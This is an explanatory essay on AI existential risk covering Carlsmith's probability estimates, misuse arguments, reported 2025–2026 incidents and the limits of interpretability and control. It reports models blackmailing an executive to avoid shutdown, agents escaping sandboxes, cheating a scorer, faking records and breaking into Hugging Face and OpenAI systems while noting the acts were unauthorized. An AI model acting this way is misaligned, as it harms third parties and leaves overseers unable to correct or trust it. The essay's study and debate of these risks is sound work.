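Carlsmith tried to quantify the whole argument. He considered AI that outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. He then estimated the probability of each of six events happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and combined these to estimate the probability of all six.

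In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment estimated the same six probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their estimates with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% |
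| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some of the AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six figures gives about 5%. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises exactly.

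Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise on forecasts of AI progress, and he doubted the second because planning might not be all that useful. The third premise is that companies would find an AI with hidden faults much easier to build than a safe one, and tempting enough to release, even if they didn't want a dangerous AI. Carlsmith gave this only 40%, because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and laws and the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful.

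The fourth premise sets the threshold at a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. AI would have to do that much damage even though people had probably seen smaller failures and had strong reasons to prevent larger ones. Carlsmith still thought this more likely than not, because some companies and countries would be less careful than others and would put pressure on the rest. The fifth premise covers the much larger step from a disaster of that size to the permanent loss of human control.

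The last premise is partly a moral question. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI could turn out to be right, especially if AI systems are conscious, but he thinks people should choose it deliberately, not have it forced on them. The superforecasters gave this premise 40%, far below his 95%, but using their figure in his calculation only lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.2%. Using their 5% for the fifth premise instead would lower it to about 0.6%. So the two sides differ most over whether people could regain control after a disaster, and much less over whether dangerous AI is likely.

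In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Changes to the first two figures could now explain much of an increase that size. Companies already sell AI that plans and acts, and it can prove theorems that very few people could. Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other four figures the same gives a total of 9.9%. But the other figures might change too. If such AI arrives decades before 2070, people will have had less time to learn how to make it safe, but there will also be more time before the deadline for it to cause a disaster, or for people to see that it won't.

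### Can anyone multiply their way to an answer?

Multiplying the figures is valid as long as each one assumes the earlier premises are true, but that is hard to imagine. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, that would suggest governments are bad at controlling it, so the chance that they fail again should go up. Someone who forgets this will get a final probability that is too low.

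Soares thinks Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises, is biased toward low estimates of the risk. People who want to seem reasonable avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If they give 50% to each of six premises, the result is 1.6%, however dangerous AI really is. With three premises, it would be 12.5%. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was too low.

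He also showed how the same method could produce a frightening answer. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that people might well survive even if some of these conditions fail. That is fair, but he acknowledges that catastrophe could also happen if some of his own six premises are false.

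Using fewer premises can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding steps that might fail. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in a philosophy journal, discusses an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who is unsure about both and gives each a 50% chance gets a 25% chance of destruction. Errors also multiply, so if all six of Carlsmith's figures are a fifth too high, the total is about three times what it should be.

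The superforecasters' answers show this problem. Multiplying their median figures gives about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for his own premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that he spends most of his time with people who share his concern. He took the superforecasters' lower figures as some evidence that he was too pessimistic, but their written arguments did not persuade him much.

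The calculation is most useful for finding out where people disagree. It is not a very reliable measure of the danger, whether the result is 1%, 5% or 77%.

### The danger of an obedient superintelligence

Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI does what the wrong people want. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether a person or a machine uses it. He regards an AI that escapes human control as only one example of this danger.

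Nielsen's argument starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technology might be so destructive that civilisation would not survive its discovery. Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a technology this destructive that is also cheap and easy to make. Nobody knows of one, but a superintelligence that sped up science would speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies along with useful ones. For example, the same understanding of physics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

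Experts can also miss a danger in their own designs. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought would do nothing took part in the reaction.

A few people have tried to end the world, and a superintelligent AI might have made them more capable. The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about an apocalypse, and by the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult had the intention and some of the materials, but it lacked the competence to use them on that scale, and its attacks killed dozens.

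An aligned AI would presumably refuse to help such a group. Nielsen replies that somebody will build one that doesn't, because armed forces will want AI without such limits, and so will some people who dislike restrictions. He cites a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which removed the safeguards from a freely available model for a few hundred dollars. He compares making AI safe to making matches safe. A society protects itself from fire mainly with building codes, alarms and fire brigades, and the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection in 2014.

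Nielsen therefore thinks that much alignment research makes matters worse. He argues that training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped set off the race towards superintelligence. He may be right, though it is hard to know how the race would have gone without that training, and he accepts that nobody wants AI out of control. His colleague Steve Byrnes objects that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, the outcome depends on whether it is aligned. An AI that already ran power grids, farms and armies could also harm people without discovering any recipe for ruin.

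The hypothesis is also uncertain. People have so far dealt with most dangerous inventions as the problems appeared, and both defenders and attackers would have superintelligence. Nielsen answers that starting a fire is much easier than protecting a city from one, and that laws and institutions change more slowly than technology. His argument is convincing for some weapons, but attackers may not have the advantage in every field. He admits that people's intuitions about this differ greatly and that little evidence can settle the question before superintelligence arrives.

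A government or company that controlled the only superintelligence could use it to dominate others, and Nielsen observes that the desire to dominate is common. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Nielsen writes that on at least two occasions during the Cold War, a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials, and that always obeyed, would remove this check.

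Aligning AI only in the narrow sense of making it obedient would reduce the danger from AI itself but could increase the danger from the people who control it. Developers could instead train AI to refuse orders to help with a coup, but it would then have to judge which orders are legitimate. If it judged badly, it might also refuse correction.

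## What have tests and incidents shown about dangerous behaviour so far?

Evidence from real systems now supports several steps in the argument that AI could be dangerous. AI models have pursued goals that their developers didn't intend, crossed limits that they had noted in their own written reasoning, and gained access to computers in case it proved useful. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents behaved like this during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But no published investigation has found a model with a lasting plan to gain power, and the most serious incidents happened in tests where developers had switched off some of their usual safeguards.

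### Blackmail at a made-up company

The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model would harm its own employer to avoid replacement or to achieve its goal. It gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. In 100 trials per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time.

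Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario left the model little choice except blackmail or failure, and that it put the compromising facts conveniently close together. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticises this kind of work more broadly. It compares studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, in which scientists reported that chimpanzees had learned to sign, but critics later found that the animals were often copying their trainers. The paper argues that the AI studies repeat some of the same mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking proper comparison conditions, and using words that imply intentions nobody has demonstrated. For example, calling a model's threatening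 email "scheming" implies that the model has a goal of its own and is hiding it, which the email doesn't show. In some tests, researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so a model that misbehaved was partly following instructions.

The criticism is right about the rates. A figure of 96% in a scenario built to tempt the model is almost no evidence of how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, just as a crash test doesn't measure how often drivers crash. But the experiment did show that training these models to behave decently had not ruled out blackmail.

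### Harm that nobody planned

AISI, the critics' own institute, later reported an unscripted incident during a hacking exercise it had given Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

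Anthropic had found similar cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions when Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. This partly excuses the models, since a person who was sure that everything within reach was fake might have done the same.

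In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic attributed its own incidents and AISI's partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning towards whatever conclusion let them continue the task, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

To see how common such cases were, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is limited reassurance, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking and the reviewer was itself a Claude model. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it mistakenly left out a set of tests that also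 had internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others that got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

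### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test in which they were supposed to hack only practice programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the test as ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

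Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on OpenAI's internal systems, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the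 attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents gained nothing from it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But their instructions required them to get the flag by solving the task, and a published paper on ExploitGym describes a check for whether they had. So the agents set out to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag.

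Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It had also reported the breach to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test runs, and the next day the company connected them with the attack. The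 agents had taken a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but none from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then restricted access to the main model involved, a research model it had never meant to release.

### Cheating or loss of control?

People who were not alarmed stressed the agents' goals. Brian Jackson, the analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were trying to complete a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found some support for a calmer view. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

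OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The lack of malice does not reassure people who fear loss of control, because they never argued that an AI had to be malicious to be dangerous. The only goal of Omohundro's chess robot, for example, was to win at chess. In the incident, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might help the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

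The detailed reports, which came out a month after Jackson spoke, weaken his point about shutting the models down, because someone has to notice a problem first. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what that meant. They happened to wipe the board while repairing the system, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring had not been running on these tests.

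The incident also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce drives nobody chose. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then rewarded it. But a drive to pass the test by any means is a familiar fault, like that of the boat-racing AI that went round in circles collecting points, and not the kind of strange, hidden goal that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

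Other details fit the argument less well. Omohundro expected an AI to protect both itself and its goal. Yet some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, such as crashing the program they were meant to attack, because the results might help the others. The group's success may have become their goal, but if so, they had picked it up from messages on a board, which hardly suggests that they were guarding a fixed aim of their own. A takeover would also require much better planning than these agents showed. They got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

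The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but those the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is somewhat comforting, though a faked record could mislead a person as easily as a program. In separate monitoring, Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception, but Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

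Some of Summerfield and colleagues' worries apply to the METR investigation too. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably, exaggerated how well they coordinated, or even lied. OpenAI also limited the study to the period up to 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems. Anecdotes about what one agent did for another therefore deserve some caution. The main facts do not depend on these anecdotes, because Hugging Face found the intruders on its servers before OpenAI knew it had sent them.

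### Fewer escapes in later tests

Developers can make this behaviour rarer, at least in tests. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a test of how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. A sandbox is the isolated computer environment in which an agent is meant to stay. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape.

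Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, according to Kovacs, so weaker skills are unlikely to explain the improvement. A model can evidently become more capable and less likely to overstep at the same time.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic reduced a general willingness to cross boundaries or only the particular habit that the summer's incidents exposed. The model might also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of that effect.

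Good test results have also been misleading before. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the company's automated assessment rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to an earlier model's. The same model later affected real people in AISI's exercise. A model can score well on a broad average and still behave badly in one kind of situation, such as a hard hacking task with a way out.

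Even rare escapes would be a problem for a company that runs many agents. If each of 100 agents independently had a 3% chance of leaving its sandbox, the chance that at least one would leave is about 95%. The real risk per agent may be much lower, because companies don't normally weaken their sandboxes on purpose. But agents that can communicate may need only one of them to find a way through. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, and by the following afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack.

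## Would the danger remain if AI systems could be fully understood?

Some of the danger would remain. If developers could see exactly what an AI system was trying to do and why, a dangerous system could no longer pass for a safe one, provided someone checked. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents wrote in plain English that they were overstepping, then carried on, and OpenAI didn't find out until days later. Understanding AI systems would also do little to stop people who want to use them to do harm, or companies that knowingly take a risk because a rival might get there first.

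### Four kinds of opacity

People call AI a "black box" for at least four reasons, and each has its own remedy.

Outsiders can't read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, but Anthropic's staff can, and the company could publish it.

AI systems are sometimes opaque because the user lacks expertise, which education can fix. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the episode to show why it helps to know how such systems are made. Someone who thinks of Grok as ordinary software will probably assume that an engineer told it to behave like that, while someone who knows about training will see that the behavior may have surprised its makers too.

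Neural networks are often too complex for even experts to understand. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a bank whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. He points out that a list of all the facts and their weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result. Engineers could turn the network into a huge set of "if" statements, but he thinks that would make it "human-readable not human-understandable".

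A future AI might have reasons that people couldn't follow even if it explained them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines showing the correct design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of. A patient teacher could have taught them the physics in a few years, but Yampolskiy thinks some of a superintelligence's ideas would be beyond any person, no matter how much teaching they received.

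Secrecy and lack of expertise make AI harder to govern, but only complexity, or reasoning beyond human grasp, could keep a system's own developers from noticing a dangerous goal.

### The case that opacity is the main problem

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, give the simplest version of this case, in four premises.

They start from the claim that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works. This is only partly true, and they mention drug development as a possible exception. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, so trial and error can produce useful and fairly safe products. But tests of an AI model may be more misleading than drug trials, because the model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a likely test.

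The next premise is that developers train AI instead of designing it by hand, so they don't know what mechanisms it uses. Few specialists dispute this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page on the book's website, leading interpretability researchers immediately objected, and a partner at the firm later admitted that the statement wasn't true.

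Grace and colleagues then claim that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences. This is plausible, other things being equal, because engineers who know what each part does can predict the effect of changing it. But the harm a mistake causes depends on what the system is allowed to do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes an opaque camera system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. Nothing happens if a guard checks the video, but if the system controls a weapon that fires by itself, the person may be dead before anyone can step in.

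The last premise is that if such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic. This is hard to deny, but the full argument only shows that AI is riskier than a technology people understand. Grace and colleagues list this counterargument themselves. If opacity makes a disaster ten times as likely, the increase matters a great deal when the starting risk is 1% but very little when it is one in a billion, and the starting risk has to be estimated from the other arguments for danger.

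In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei regards many of the risks of generative AI as "ultimately consequences" of the models' opacity. Developers can't see a model's mechanisms, so they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Testing helps, but a deceptive model may mislead the testers. Amodei compares relying on such tests to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

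He hopes for something like a medical scan of an AI model that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would treat the model, then scan it again to see whether the treatment worked. He warns against training a model directly on the scan results, because it might learn to hide these tendencies instead of losing them.

Amodei thinks seeing inside AI models would also reduce misuse. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", tricks that get round the refusals, and a company can discover a jailbreak only when somebody tries it. If the company could see how the model works, it might be able to block all jailbreaks at once and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

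Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI instead of building it. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have said what every number in it meant. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares developers of language models to gardeners who plant, water and weed, and then asks, "how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

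Opacity and unintended goals both come from the way developers grow AI, but solving one problem wouldn't automatically solve the other. A gardener who learned exactly how a tomato plant worked would still have the same plant. Yudkowsky and Soares strongly support interpretability research, but they write that reading an AI's thoughts doesn't by itself let anyone rearrange them.

### Is control impossible in principle?

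Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping claim, that nobody will ever be able to fully control a superintelligence. He sets it out with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt in a magazine article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). To control an AI, they argue, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They think none of this is possible with a superintelligence. People would have to be as intelligent as it is to predict exactly how it would reach its goals.

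Yampolskiy bases one of his arguments against explanation on data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full description of the system without leaving out anything relevant. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions must therefore have no explanation that is both shorter and complete.

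The mathematics is correct, but people rarely need complete explanations. A doctor can explain that a patient died of a blocked artery without describing every cell. Someone checking an AI for safety may only need to know whether it is trying to deceive them, and the compression argument doesn't show that this answer must be long.

The argument about prediction has a similar gap, because a system's outcomes can be predictable even when its actions aren't, as Yampolskiy himself notes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). A club player can't guess a strong chess program's next move but can be fairly sure of losing. If people could be equally sure that an AI's actions would leave everyone alive, they wouldn't need to predict each one.

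Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, also relies on Rice's theorem, a proof in computer science that no automatic test can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, such as ever deleting a file. The theorem applies even when every line of the program is visible, so transparency wouldn't remove this limit.

But engineers can design one particular program so that they can check it, without having to test every possible program. Yampolskiy concedes this in theory but doubts it will happen. He observes that a leading conference might have 10,000 attendees, of whom about 100 go to a safety workshop. Even if those 100 were ten times as productive as everyone else, he calculates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. Conference attendance is a poor basis for this estimate, because a few large companies lead the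 field and how they work has little to do with who goes to which workshop. His underlying worry is more reasonable, since a trained network is closer to an arbitrary program than to one designed to be checked.

Given Yampolskiy's arguments, it is very unlikely that anyone could *guarantee* the safety of a superintelligence. He and Hunt consider anything less unacceptable when human survival is at stake. But people have no guarantee of surviving without superintelligence either, so the size of the remaining risk still matters.

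### Danger without anything hidden

The older arguments for danger didn't depend on AI systems being hard to understand. Good worried about whether the machine would be docile, not whether anyone could read it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even though its engineers had written down its goal. Bostrom's claim that machines with very different goals would all pursue resources applies just as well when everyone knows those goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes Bostrom's control problem as a version of a familiar economic problem, getting another party to act in one's interests. An employer can know that a salesman cares only about his commission and still have trouble getting him to treat customers fairly.

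The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that people could understand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might be able to comprehend any machine they made "sooner or later", but he worried that it might be later. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may go bankrupt before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. In both cases, the faulty objective is written down where anyone can read it.

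Wiener thought a machine's speed alone could prevent people from controlling it, but that the danger was greater when they didn't understand how it worked. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had written them, and he saw that automatic programming left designers with less understanding of how a machine reached its conclusions.

A modern example is a trading program short enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon. Suppose it places 1,000 orders a second and records which of its rules led to each one, so nothing about it is opaque. If the auditor needs ten seconds to check an order, one minute of trading takes about four working weeks to review. Thirty-six minutes of trading, the length of the 2010 Flash Crash, would take about three years. Wood and Rebera mention high-frequency trading as a case where no human is fast enough to intervene.

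A trading program that its owner fully understands could still be dangerous if the owner likes what it does. Suppose one of its rules is to place large buy orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, to fool other traders into thinking prices are about to rise. The owner wrote that rule and understands it completely, so giving the owner more insight into the program would change nothing. It would help if a regulator could understand the program too.

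Letting another machine do the checking partly solves the speed problem. An exchange can halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and a trustworthy AI could read another AI's reasoning as fast as it appeared. Investigators already depend on something like this, since METR needed a model's help to read what the Hugging Face agents had written. But waiting for approval slows a system down, so a firm that makes its AI wait may lose business to one that takes the risk.

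That pressure to race would remain even if developers fully understood their AI systems. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, points out that a cautious project can stop when it finds that its AI is dangerous, but that this won't stop an incautious one. Clear evidence of danger might persuade governments to restrain everybody, though MIRI doesn't think this is certain. Understanding could also speed up the race, because someone who can see where an AI's reasoning goes wrong can use that knowledge to make it more capable.

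Transparency might also help people who want to use AI to dominate others. A ruler with an army of AI systems, for example, could use it to learn in advance which of them might refuse an order.

Even with an obedient AI and well-meaning owners, some hard decisions would remain. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists questions that an intelligence explosion could raise faster than institutions can deal with them, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. People could understand every AI involved and still have too little time to settle them well.

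### What perfect transparency would change

To see how much of the danger comes from not understanding AI systems, suppose that the people responsible for an AI could ask what it was aiming at and why, and always got a true answer that they could understand. This may never be possible for a superintelligence. The table shows how having such answers would affect each step in the argument that AI is dangerous.

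| Step in the argument | Effect of perfect transparency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | Untouched | Being readable doesn't make a system weaker |
| Most ambitious goals give an AI a reason to seek power | Untouched | The reason comes from the goal, whether or not people know the goal |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Weakened | Developers can see a wrong goal and train again, but may not know how to produce the right one |
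| A dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel | Removed | Its developers can see what it intends to do later |
| Somebody releases a dangerous AI | Weakened | Nobody does so by mistake, but some may do so knowingly |
| The AI overpowers people who try to stop it | Weakened | They can see its plans, but may be too slow or too weak to block them |
| People use an obedient AI to do harm | Mostly untouched | The AI has no hidden goal to discover |

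Transparency would remove one of the most important steps in the argument that AI is dangerous, because developers who could read an AI's intentions wouldn't have to guess them from how it behaved while it was weak.

MIRI doubts that seeing inside AI systems would help so much. It argues that if developers reject every model that has dangerous thoughts, training may drive those thoughts "underground", where the tools can't find them. This is a serious objection to imperfect tools, though a perfect tool would still find them. Suppose half of all training runs produce a dangerous model and a tool misses 1% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If training against the tool caused it to miss half of them, the chance would rise to one in three. Nearly perfect transparency could therefore be much less useful than it appears in the table.

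MIRI also argues that an AI has no separate "badness" circuits to look for, because the persistence that makes it useful could also make it dangerous. That would be a problem for a tool that could detect only persistence, but someone who could also see what the AI was trying to do could tell whether it was working to finish a report or to disable the off switch.

Developers who could see that an AI had a bad goal might still not know how to replace it. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that finding out a moderately strong AI is planning to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger one that has no such plan. He is right that the discovery wouldn't be enough, but developers who could check whether each attempted fix had worked would learn much faster than they do now, when they often can't tell whether they have fixed a fault or only its symptoms.

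Carlsmith's estimate gives a rough idea of how much transparency might reduce the risk. He gave a 40% probability that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive. Transparency would make it much harder for unsafe AI to look attractive. If that lowered the 40% to 10% and changed nothing else, his estimate of the total risk would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. The 10% is only an illustration, and his total leaves out deliberate misuse.

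Transparency could also increase some of the risk by leading people to use AI more. Amodei notes that AI isn't used for some financial and safety-critical work because it is opaque, and that the law prevents its use in some mortgage decisions because lenders must be able to explain them. If people could understand how AI makes decisions, they would probably give it more of this work, and therefore more control.

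In an open conflict, reading an AI's plans might be surprisingly helpful. A chess player who could see a program's full analysis during a game could use the best replies in it against the program. People who could read a superintelligence's plans might similarly learn how to stop it, if they had enough time and still controlled enough of the world to act.

### What follows from not knowing?

Not understanding AI systems also makes it harder to be sure that disaster is coming. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. Yet Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows what even GPT-3, a 2020 language model, is thinking, and also that its thoughts are very likely "incredibly alien". It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the thoughts are alien if nobody can read them.

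Amodei also argues that because models are opaque, researchers can't catch one thinking about how to gain power. In 2025, the case for this danger therefore rested mainly on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions. The incidents of 2026 have since supplied better evidence, but they still don't show what goals a much more capable AI would have.

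MIRI replies that not knowing the details is no reason for optimism. A person with a lottery ticket doesn't know which number will win, but would be foolish to put the odds of winning at 50%. In MIRI's view, most goals a superintelligence could have would be fatal for people, so a good outcome is also very unlikely.

This argument works only if training picks goals roughly at random. It almost certainly doesn't, but AI systems are too opaque for anyone to say how far the odds are from random. The comparison with chess has the same weakness. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat them because they know its goal is to win, but they don't know what goals a future superintelligence would have.

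Not knowing how AI systems work is a much better reason to be cautious about them than to be certain they will cause harm. If nobody has calculated how much weight a bridge can bear, nobody can say that it will collapse under a lorry, but there is good reason not to drive one across. Hunt and Yampolskiy therefore want companies to have to show that their AI is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

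Uncertainty about who is right also makes the risk harder to dismiss. Suppose someone gives MIRI's 90% a one-in-ten chance of being about right and otherwise accepts the superforecasters' 1%. The weighted average is about 10%, which is still alarming for a risk of that kind, though the two figures rest on somewhat different assumptions.

How long caution is needed depends on whether people can ever understand AI. Amodei thinks they can, and he wants democracies to use part of any lead over their rivals to give interpretability research time to catch up. Hunt and Yampolskiy also call for a pause, but if they are right that nobody can explain or predict a superintelligence, a pause would never make it safe to build one, and their argument would justify giving up on superintelligence permanently.

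## How much can researchers now see of what happens inside an AI system?

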